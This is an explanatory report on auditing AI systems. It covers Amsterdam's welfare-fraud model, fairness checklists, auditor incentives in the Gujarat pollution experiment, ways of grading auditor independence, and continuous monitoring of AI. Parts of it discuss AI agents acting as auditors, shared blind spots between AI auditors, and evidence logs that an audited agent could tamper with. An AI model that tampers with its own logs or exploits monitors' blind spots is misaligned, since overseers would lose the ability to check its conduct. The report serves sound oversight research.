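The city decided to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This aim is reasonable, but it conflicts with giving blameless applicants in each group the same chance of being flagged. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 13.7/53, or 26%, chance of being flagged, compared with 13.7/40, or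 34%, for a blameless non-Dutch applicant. As long as the groups differ in this way, no adjustment can equalise both measures unless the model stops making false accusations altogether. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another, which is too strong as a general rule.

To reach its target, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap on the fourth measure grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

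A checklist can at least get teams to document such choices. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Boily, 2021), a summary of work by Madaio and colleagues, reports that under their checklist, teams should document any compromise and consider dropping the project. Amsterdam could have written down why it chose the second measure and still not known about the parents.

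### What happened in the Amsterdam pilot

In 2023, the city piloted Smart Check on new applications. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. Flagged applicants could now face a real investigation. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

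Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the number of flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have corrected for this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time without any real difference. The published accounts do not include a significance test.

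The project team wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias.

The checks before launch wrongly led the city to expect a fair and accurate model. The check during the pilot worked because the city had decided beforehand what to measure and measured real decisions, and because an official with the power to stop the project did so. But this check was also limited to a fixed list. It caught the reversal because the list included gender and nationality. The list did not include parenthood, so the check missed the problem with parents, which Lighthouse Reports found later by asking for results the city had never calculated.

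Stopping the pilot did not make the welfare office fair, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had tested them too and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists more equal treatment of groups among its advantages.

### What practitioners hoped for and feared

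In a 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues wanted to know what a fairness checklist would do inside a company. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, mostly product managers, data scientists, engineers and designers. After 14 interviews, they held 27 workshops in which participants marked checklist items as easy or difficult, suggested changes and reacted to sketches of how a team might use the list.

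Work on fairness in these companies usually depended on a few committed people. One participant described having to be the "annoying squeaky wheel", because no stage of the process required anyone to raise the subject. Others worried about their careers. Participants hoped a checklist would give such people official backing, make sure fairness work received time and staff, and help teams that wanted to do the right thing but didn't know what to ask.

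They also feared that teams would do the minimum. One expected highly procedural processes to produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another pointed out that teams could easily game an item about whether they had met a certain number. A third recalled people who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their software was secure.

The researchers therefore wrote items that start discussions. The list covers six stages of a project, from first idea to changes after launch. Teams using it are supposed to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms to different groups and define their own fairness criteria. There are no set thresholds. This makes the list more open than most, but two teams could complete it equally well while applying very different standards.

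The study recorded what people expected from a checklist but did not test whether products became fairer. Its participants were volunteers, recruited partly through colleagues, and may have cared more about fairness than most. A later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examined how teams adapt a fairness checklist to their own product, because general-purpose lists can be too vague to use.

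### What checklists do well

Checklists help when experts already know which steps matter and the main danger is that they will forget one. The best evidence comes from surgery, because researchers there have counted deaths and complications.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) describes a trial of a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The list was meant to improve consistency as well as communication within the surgical team. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) examined 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each of the three-month periods before and after they adopted a checklist.

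| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Checklists may still have had a modest benefit in the Ontario study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving in the 2009 study. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, so the checklist had less to prevent.

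The hospitals may not have used the list as intended either, since a surgeon can tick an item without speaking to anyone. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports his doubts that hospitals were using the list as fully as they said.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. In Scotland, a national programme that included the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths among non-surgical patients showed no similar fall, so a general trend is a less likely cause, but the programme also included other safety measures. In *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists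 to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues argue that much depends on how a hospital introduces the checklist, and that surgical teams have to change their behaviour for it to work. They built a twelve-part programme in South Carolina to help teams do this.

A simple checklist could prevent many omissions in AI assessments, such as the version numbers missing from most of the New York City audit reports. "State the version" is a good checklist item because everyone knows what a correct answer looks like. The question "Is the tool fair to everyone it affects?" is a poor item because assessors will overlook any group they haven't thought of, however carefully they answer.

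### Open-ended assessment

Some methods leave the list of concerns open. In Z-Inspection, a team from fields such as medicine, law, ethics and computer science studies one AI system in its setting. It works through scenarios of how people will use the system, looks for conflicts between values, and only then relates its findings to general principles. For the ranking tool, a recruiter on the team might describe how managers treat gaps in a CV, which could bring up the carers' problem.

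An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. The vendor might claim that the tool does not disadvantage carers, explain why it believes this and attach evidence to each step. A reviewer can challenge any step, for instance by pointing out that the test data contained no one with a career break longer than a year. But the vendor usually chooses the claims, so if it has never thought about carers, the argument may look complete without them.

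Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, proposes watching developers at work. An auditor who starts from a fixed set of values may overlook whatever does not fit them, and interviews after the event rarely reveal which alternatives the developers rejected. For about three months, Wu attended meetings and took notes on everyday decisions in a team that was building an AI system for reporting on conferences. Observation can uncover choices that never reach the official documents, but it takes a lot of time and requires a company to let an outsider into its meetings.

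Affected people can report harms that no expert has foreseen, because they see what the system does to them. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council warned of the risk of discrimination long before the pilot. But it objected to the whole idea, and could not have told the city which groups the model would wrongly flag. People also need to know that a system has assessed them before they can report its harms, and job applicants in New York City rarely do.

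All these methods make comparison harder. Suppose one team finds three problems in the first ranking tool and another team finds seven in its rival. The rival may be worse, or the second team may have been more thorough, had better access or included someone who had been a carer. Open-ended assessment also leaves more to judgement than the rubric that the three psychiatrists disagreed over.

The supermarket chain could reduce the problem by asking both teams to run the same core tests, which it would use to compare the tools, and then spend the same number of days looking for other problems. A team that found one would record who it affects, how badly and on what evidence, and the chain could ask the other team to check its own tool for it. If the carers' problem appeared in either tool, the chain could add a test for career breaks to the core tests the following year.

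## How does an audit become a formality?

Suppose the supermarket chain adds the test for career breaks, and the vendor runs it every quarter. Each time, the tool ranks most carers near the bottom. The vendor's risk committee notes the result, marks the item "reviewed" and takes no action. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor finds four signed sets of minutes and concludes that the vendor reviews its risks. This is procedural formalism, which means treating completion of a required procedure as proof that it achieved its purpose.

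Formalism differs from fraud because the records can be true. Inventing the test results would be fraud, as was Volkswagen's use of software that made its diesel cars look cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Formalism also differs from an incomplete checklist. Adding items would not help, because the carers' problem is now on the list and the vendor has measured it correctly. The auditor could detect the formalism only by asking what the vendor changed after seeing the results.

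Formalism does make fraud easier, though. If nobody uses an audit report, an auditor risks little by making up the figures in it.

### Why organisations keep procedures that do little

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives an explanation that sociologists still use. Every organisation needs support from outsiders such as customers, investors and regulators. It can win that support by making good products if outsiders can easily judge them. Otherwise, outsiders look for recognised signs of good management, such as a safety department or a professional analysis, whether or not anyone reads the analysis.

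But general rules often fit the daily work badly. An organisation might work less well if it followed them strictly, but it would lose support if it dropped them. Many organisations therefore keep the official structure, let their staff work however gets the job done, and avoid checking closely whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It need not be cynical, since the staff may sincerely believe that the rule is pointless and their own way is better. The paper proposes this theory but does not test it.

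The theory suggests which parts of an AI audit are most likely to become a formality. A buyer can easily check whether the ranking tool gives identical applications identical ranks. Checking whether the vendor "manages risks to applicants" is much harder, so buyers have to rely on the certificate, and the vendor has less to fear if its practice differs from its documents.

In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of its work, and that organisations then put their effort into being easy to audit. He called such audits "rituals of verification".

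The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that were unclear about what compliance required. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaint procedures, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. This symbolic compliance could happen again with AI. Connecticut's new law, for example, will let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing, and a judge might give an employer credit for having run a test without looking at the test's quality.

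In AI policy, "audit washing" means using a weak audit to make a company or system look accountable. Unlike decoupling, the term usually implies that the company benefits from the audit's weakness.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues point out that the audited company almost always chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor with a reputation for leniency will then win more work. If both sides already know roughly what the report will say, the auditor can also offer a lower price by skipping some measurements.

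Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. A simple difference in method would not explain this pattern.

A developer can influence an auditor through access as well as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside organisations that test the most capable AI models depend on developers for access, even though philanthropists fund much of the work. Most testing that uses confidential information takes place under individually negotiated contracts, and developers can influence its timing, its scope and what the testers publish. A tester that publishes a damaging finding may worry about losing access to the next model. Many of the paper's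 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know these pressures well but also have an interest in more auditing.

The vendor of the ranking tool could use the same methods without lying. It could choose the certifier with a reputation for being the most lenient, leave its newest product out of the scope, and show customers the certificate but not the report. The rules for AI certifiers bar the certifier from also working as the vendor's consultant, but the vendor still pays the certifier.

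### Certificates before two disasters

In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A few weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 people there. A Pakistani court later ruled that the fire was arson, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped many of the workers. An inspector could have seen these hazards by walking round the building. These events alone don't show whether the auditors were careless or the factory had prepared for their visit.

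Audits that relied on announced visits and the company's own records made it much easier for the French breast implant maker PIP to commit fraud. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. It knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French health inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010. TÜV Rheinland has said that it was a victim of the fraud. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law has since required unannounced audits.

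These disasters can't show how often certification fails, because successful audits rarely make the news. In a 2010 paper, the business scholars David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales and employment grew faster. The standard may have helped, or better-run companies may have been more likely to adopt it.

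### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed those incentives at a randomly chosen half of a group of factories.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause serious pollution to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report in a fixed format to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

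But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and an audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. A teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016) recounts that manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the board had never done anything with the reports. By 2010, plants had been paying for audits for more than a decade, though hardly anyone believed the results. That year, the court kept the audits and ordered the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives".

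Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment involving 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
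- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The team called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the team also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. It could then compare what auditors reported with what independent engineers found under both systems:

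| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, only 7% of the auditors' particle readings exceeded the limit, compared with 59% of the back-check readings. The back-checks did not find the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit, but they would have if plants had been saving money by cleaning their emissions just enough to comply.

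Across all pollutants, the reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reform. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new incentives, so the result wasn't due to more honest firms being keener to join the new system.

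### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

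Average pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. New York City's bias audits have no failing result, so making them more accurate would not by itself put the same pressure on employers.

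The size of the effect is uncertain. A few very dirty plants in the old system widened the gap between the groups. The gap fell from 0.21 to 0.11 when the team capped the top 1% of readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports that plants cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. In the original article, the team found no clear change in air pollution alone.

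About 30% of the plants did not file an audit in a typical year, so they had no audit that better incentives for auditors could improve. The reform made no clear difference to that share. Some of these plants were not legally required to file, but the team suspected that especially dirty plants were staying out of the old system.

The experiment also tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus helped, because auditors at the reformed plants suddenly reported more pollution when it started. But every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

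The team tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and leave out some of the plants' costs.

### What Gujarat left out

The pollution board approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission to introduce it. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders, reports that random assignment and fixed fees began in 2015. But by 2019, the board had not introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials examined the audit reports instead, which could reveal a missing page but probably not a carefully invented reading.

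This omission matters because the four changes supported each other. Duflo and colleagues argue that, without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for the full package but weak evidence for the version Gujarat adopted. J-PAL does not mention the omission when it says the board expanded the tested reforms across the state.

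Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems but made no changes. According to 3ie, neither state had existing third-party auditors, and plants there could still certify their own compliance once a year.

India has since introduced national rules for environmental audits, which took effect in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that a designated agency certifies the auditors, who are assigned to projects at random and may not work on any to which they have personal or financial links. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment told the magazine that audits could become "just another compliance formality" unless companies have to publish key figures. Law and Other Things'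 *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in how powers are assigned could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### What AI assurance professionals report

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI auditors, but some of them have described the problem themselves. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards or train auditors. The project was a collaboration between the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

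The interviewees' main complaint about standards was that many requirements are binary. For example, an assessor checks whether a company has carried out an impact assessment, but not whether the assessment was any good. One auditor said a company could comply with some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria by doing very little work or an enormous amount: "I could build a Walmart between the two". A certificate records compliance in either case, so a company that does more gets no credit for the extra work.

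The interviewees disagreed about whether to accept weak standards for now. Some thought an imperfect standard would get companies used to being audited, and a better one could follow. Others feared that a weak standard would reduce audits to symbolic compliance and damage the profession's reputation while it was still forming. Gujarat's experience partly supports both views. Its old audits were nearly useless for over a decade, but they left the state with trained auditors and a legal framework, which made the reform possible.

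Nearly all the interviewees saw benefits in certifying or accrediting auditors but doubted it would solve the problem. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others indicate real ability, and it is hard to tell which is which. Many also suggested that their own organisation was the best one to do the certifying. These are the opinions of 15 people with careers in the field, so they can't show how common empty audits are. But people who sell or promote assurance have little to gain from exaggerating its weaknesses, which makes their criticism of binary requirements more credible.

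### Would central payment and back-checks work for AI?

Gujarat could impose an auditor on a plant because the audits were compulsory and the board could close a plant that failed to file one. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so a vendor that disliked its assigned certifier could do without the certificate. A large customer such as the supermarket chain might have enough power to change this by requiring every bidder to pay a fixed fee into a pool and accept whichever auditor the chain drew at random.

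Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, funds run by regulators and a levy on the industry. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well each works. They consider insurers promising, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. However, an insurer mainly cares about losses it might have to cover, so it has less reason to worry about carers who never sue because they never find out that a tool ranked them last.

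Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of the most capable models at specialised organisations. Auditors may also need months to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors to such companies for several years at a time.

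Back-checks should transfer well to AI tests that another laboratory can repeat. A second laboratory could rerun the test with reworded applications, or recalculate the impact ratio from the original records. A random sample would be enough. If each result has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten results has only an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of having none of them checked.

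Judgements are harder to back-check than facts. If a second auditor finds the vendor's risk process inadequate after the first approved it, the first may have been lenient, or the two may honestly disagree, as the three psychiatrists did when they rated the same replies. Back-checks could still establish simpler facts, such as whether the vendor changed anything after its committee marked the carers' results "reviewed".

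### Accreditation and auditing the auditors

Gujarat's old system shows the limits of accreditation. The auditors had the required degrees, renewed their certification and rotated between plants, yet many reported false readings. The board had the power to strike them off, but it lacked regular independent measurements showing whose readings were wrong. Rules on competence and conflicts of interest may keep out unqualified auditors, but they are much less useful if nobody checks the auditors' results.

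Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and other safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard contract terms, and wait for a period before moving between an auditing firm and an AI company.

They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals in the early 2000s. The board decides who may audit publicly traded companies, and it investigates and fines auditors, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

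A body that oversees auditors could itself become a formality if its inspectors only confirm that each auditor's file contains the right documents. They would learn more by repeating the tests from a random sample of audits.

### Grading independence

Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading independence from 0 to 3 instead. They designed their method for audits of AI agents, and for audits in which an AI agent is itself the auditor. Two of their three scales work as follows:

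| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation paid by the audited company | Tampering after an outside witness has registered the record |
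| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication before anyone registers the record |

The third scale measures how many components an AI auditor shares with the system it audits, such as the underlying model. Two systems built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

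probability that both miss it = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two AI auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% will, and if it is 1, 20% will, so the second auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. With a correlation of 0.5, ten AI auditors provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can provide as much as two independent ones.

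The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An outside firm paid by the vendor can score at most 2 for control, and if the firm relies on logs that the vendor could edit, the whole audit scores at most 1. This rule prevents a company from advertising its auditor's reputation while supplying evidence that nobody can verify. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels similarly grade audits by how much they take on trust.

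Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure depends on values they chose for their model, so it is not a measurement of real audits. They acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance", as when the risk committee's minutes are impossible to forge but describe a meeting that changed nothing.

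Even an authentic record may cover less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification services that monitored public web pages for changes. In 294 of 298 cases where a page had changed, its length had stayed the same, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change and still produced a truthful record. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the check was completed, what it covered and what it left out.

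### Fixed procedures also protect people

Fixed rules protect the audited company from an auditor's whims and an honest auditor from pressure. Having fewer rules and relying more on auditors' judgement might reduce formalism, but it could also weaken these protections. Several of the professionals whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that clear standards help auditors stay independent. An auditor can tell an angry client that the tool failed a published requirement, which is easier to defend than a personal opinion. Without clear requirements, the auditor decides what is acceptable, and a client that pays the auditor can try to influence that decision.

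The Gujarat experiment supports keeping fixed procedures. Auditors in both groups measured the same pollutants and filled in the same kind of report. The reform kept this procedure but changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. A highly standardised audit can therefore produce honest results. A standard method also makes dishonest results easier to detect. The back-checks could reveal false readings only because the engineers measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors.

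But when auditors' pay depends on a fixed procedure, they have less reason to look beyond it. The formula for the Gujarat bonus covered nine measures of water and air pollution. An auditor who noticed a dangerous chemical outside those nine would have earned nothing extra for reporting it. An AI auditor with a bonus for accurate impact ratios would likewise have little reason to ask about carers.

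Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which audits would follow a standard process, but auditors could choose some of their methods and widen the scope if a new problem appeared. Companies would have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but could not unduly influence the conclusions. An auditor of the ranking tool who discovered the carers' problem would have to show the evidence. The vendor could publish a reply, but it could not have the finding removed on the grounds that career breaks were not on the original list.

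## How does a continuous audit work?

In a continuous audit, software checks the running system all the time. This is meant to catch what a single visit can't, such as problems in a model that the vendor installs in April after an audit in March. Accountants worked out most of the method decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### From telephone bills to AI

*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 1989, reprinted 2018) proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside a company's own programs that continuously record whatever matters to an auditor. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the telephone company's internal auditors, who had to check large systems that kept no paper records.

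Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explains how the AT&T system worked, using billing as an example. The system copied routine reports from the billing software to a separate workstation, which extracted a few figures, such as the total amount billed and the number of bills held back because of serious errors. It then tested whether the figures were consistent. If $10 million of charges came in, $200,000 of them failed a check, and the value of bills held over to the next day rose by $100,000, the company should have billed $9.7 million. The system set off an alarm if the amount actually billed differed from the expected amount by enough.

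Vasarhelyi recommends several levels of alarm. The mildest alarms signal faults in the audit software. Others go to the managers who run the system, or to the auditor, who then investigates. The most serious warn the auditor and top management of a crisis. Tests that auditors used to run once a year can now run every day, and the auditor has to step in only when something looks wrong.

The method had two practical problems. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations lacked the data and experience to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Also, a system with many tests can produce more alarms than anyone can read. Alles, Brennan and colleagues, in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2006, reprinted 2018), ran a pilot at Siemens and found that preventing "alarm floods" was critical. They arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each to staff in a suitable role.

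Auditing an AI ranking tool is harder than testing billing, which has a right answer because the amounts must add up. No similar calculation can show whether the ranking tool treats carers fairly.

### What makes an AI audit continuous?

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, define a continuous audit of AI as a near-real-time electronic system that supports auditors by automatically and continuously assessing whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards. They derived six criteria from earlier definitions and gave each tool or framework one point for every criterion it met:

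- It works in real time or nearly so.
- It repeats the audit regularly.
- It collects and evaluates data.
- It runs automatically.
- It uses criteria set in advance.
- It serves to fulfil legal requirements.

The last criterion is odd, since a voluntary audit can run just as often as a compulsory one. Minkkinen and colleagues consider real-time operation, repetition and automation essential, because ordinary audits often have the other three features.

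Only three of the 38 tools and frameworks in their table met all six criteria: Singapore's model framework for AI governance, draft auditing guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, and capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for assessing conformity with the EU AI Act. Twenty-five of the 38 used criteria set in advance, but only eight repeated the audit regularly.

Even three seems too high a count, because all three are guidance or procedures for people to follow, not software that could audit the ranking tool overnight. capAI consists of an internal review protocol, an external scorecard and a summary data sheet. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) reviewed capAI four years later and classed it with the frameworks that depend on documents and can't support continuous assurance.

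Under this definition, the criteria are set in advance, so a continuous audit can be a static checklist that software completes every hour. Minkkinen and colleagues left the word "principles" out of their definition because software can test only specific norms. Every check therefore misses anything the norms leave out.

A continuous audit also needs constant access to the system. Minkkinen and colleagues therefore expect it to suit a company's internal auditors better than independent ones, at least for now. An outside auditor could receive a live feed of results, but the vendor would usually control what went into it. An audit by the vendor's own staff, however often it runs, scores at most 1 out of 3 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale for grading independence.

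When an audit is automated, someone also has to audit the auditing software. If that software is as opaque as the system it checks, it will be just as hard to audit. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend keeping it simple and transparent, and suggest that certifying it might also help. A program that divides one selection rate by another is much easier to verify than an AI model that assesses whether the tool's decisions look fair.

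Some researchers use "continuous" for something slower and more open. Brackmann's *Keeping AI in Check* proposes a cycle in which people define an audit's scope, collect and assess evidence, plan changes, carry them out and begin again. Journalists, researchers and users can suggest risks at the start of each round, so a complaint from carers could change what the next audit examines. Nobody has yet evaluated the method. It would count here as a frequent periodic audit, so a buyer offered a "continuous" audit should ask whether software runs it continuously or people repeat it on a schedule.

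### From a norm to an alert

A full continuous audit has eight steps. For the ranking tool, they might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | The tool must not disadvantage women without justification |
| Indicator | Women's impact ratio for the top 100 places each week |
| Data feed | The tool's logs, combined with the sex that applicants state |
| Threshold | 0.8 |
| Alert | A message to the auditor with the week's figures and the model version |
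| Human review | The auditor looks for missing data, chance variation or a legitimate cause |
| Correction | The vendor restores an earlier model, and the auditor checks that the ratio recovers |
| Certificate status | The certifier marks the certificate "under review", then confirms or suspends it |

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) presents a blueprint that focuses on getting the right data to the auditor. First, a software service helps choose the questions the audit should answer. A second service works out which records could answer them, a third collects and stores those records while the AI system runs, and a fourth lets the auditor search them and produce reports.

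The blueprint is based on two industrial projects. In one, an AI system extracts key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency, and staff correct its mistakes. The auditors there wanted to know, for instance, how the system's average confidence in each type of fact changed over time. A drop could mean that the agency had begun to receive a new kind of permit. But a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so the records of staff corrections are probably better evidence of accuracy.

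The other project involved a shared platform for health data. One audit question was whether the platform had checked patients' consent when it collected data for a study. Software can check this much more easily than fairness, but doing so could require combining records from components that use different programming languages and file formats. Waltersdorfer and colleagues have built a prototype of part of the blueprint but have not yet evaluated it comprehensively.

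A fairness indicator may also need sensitive data. To calculate impact ratios by ethnicity, the auditor has to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts companies from processing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which now covers companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, but only where the processing is strictly necessary.

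Lupo and colleagues focus more on how the steps connect. Their ontology is a formal map of the parts of an assurance process and what passes between them. It runs from a regulation to a claim by management, then to risks and policies, controls, evidence and the audit, whose findings go back to management. If a control fails, the map shows which claim management can no longer safely make.

They then searched for audit frameworks that covered the whole route. From almost 21,000 search results they selected 13 frameworks, including Lam and colleagues' criterion audit and Z-Inspection, but found none ready for continuous use. Some defined risks and responsibilities well but relied on documents for evidence. Others collected evidence continuously but had no thresholds for deciding whether it was good enough. The vendor could have the same problem if its engineers log every ranking and its lawyers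 write a fairness policy, but nobody checks the logs against the policy.

The TAIP framework breaks each claim into objectives and ties each objective to a source of evidence and a threshold. The audit can run on a schedule or when a particular event occurs, such as a change to the model. TAIP is designed partly for AI agents that a company creates for one task and deletes seconds later, because a yearly audit could not observe such an agent while it runs. Instead, an audit would start when the agent starts and cover only that run.

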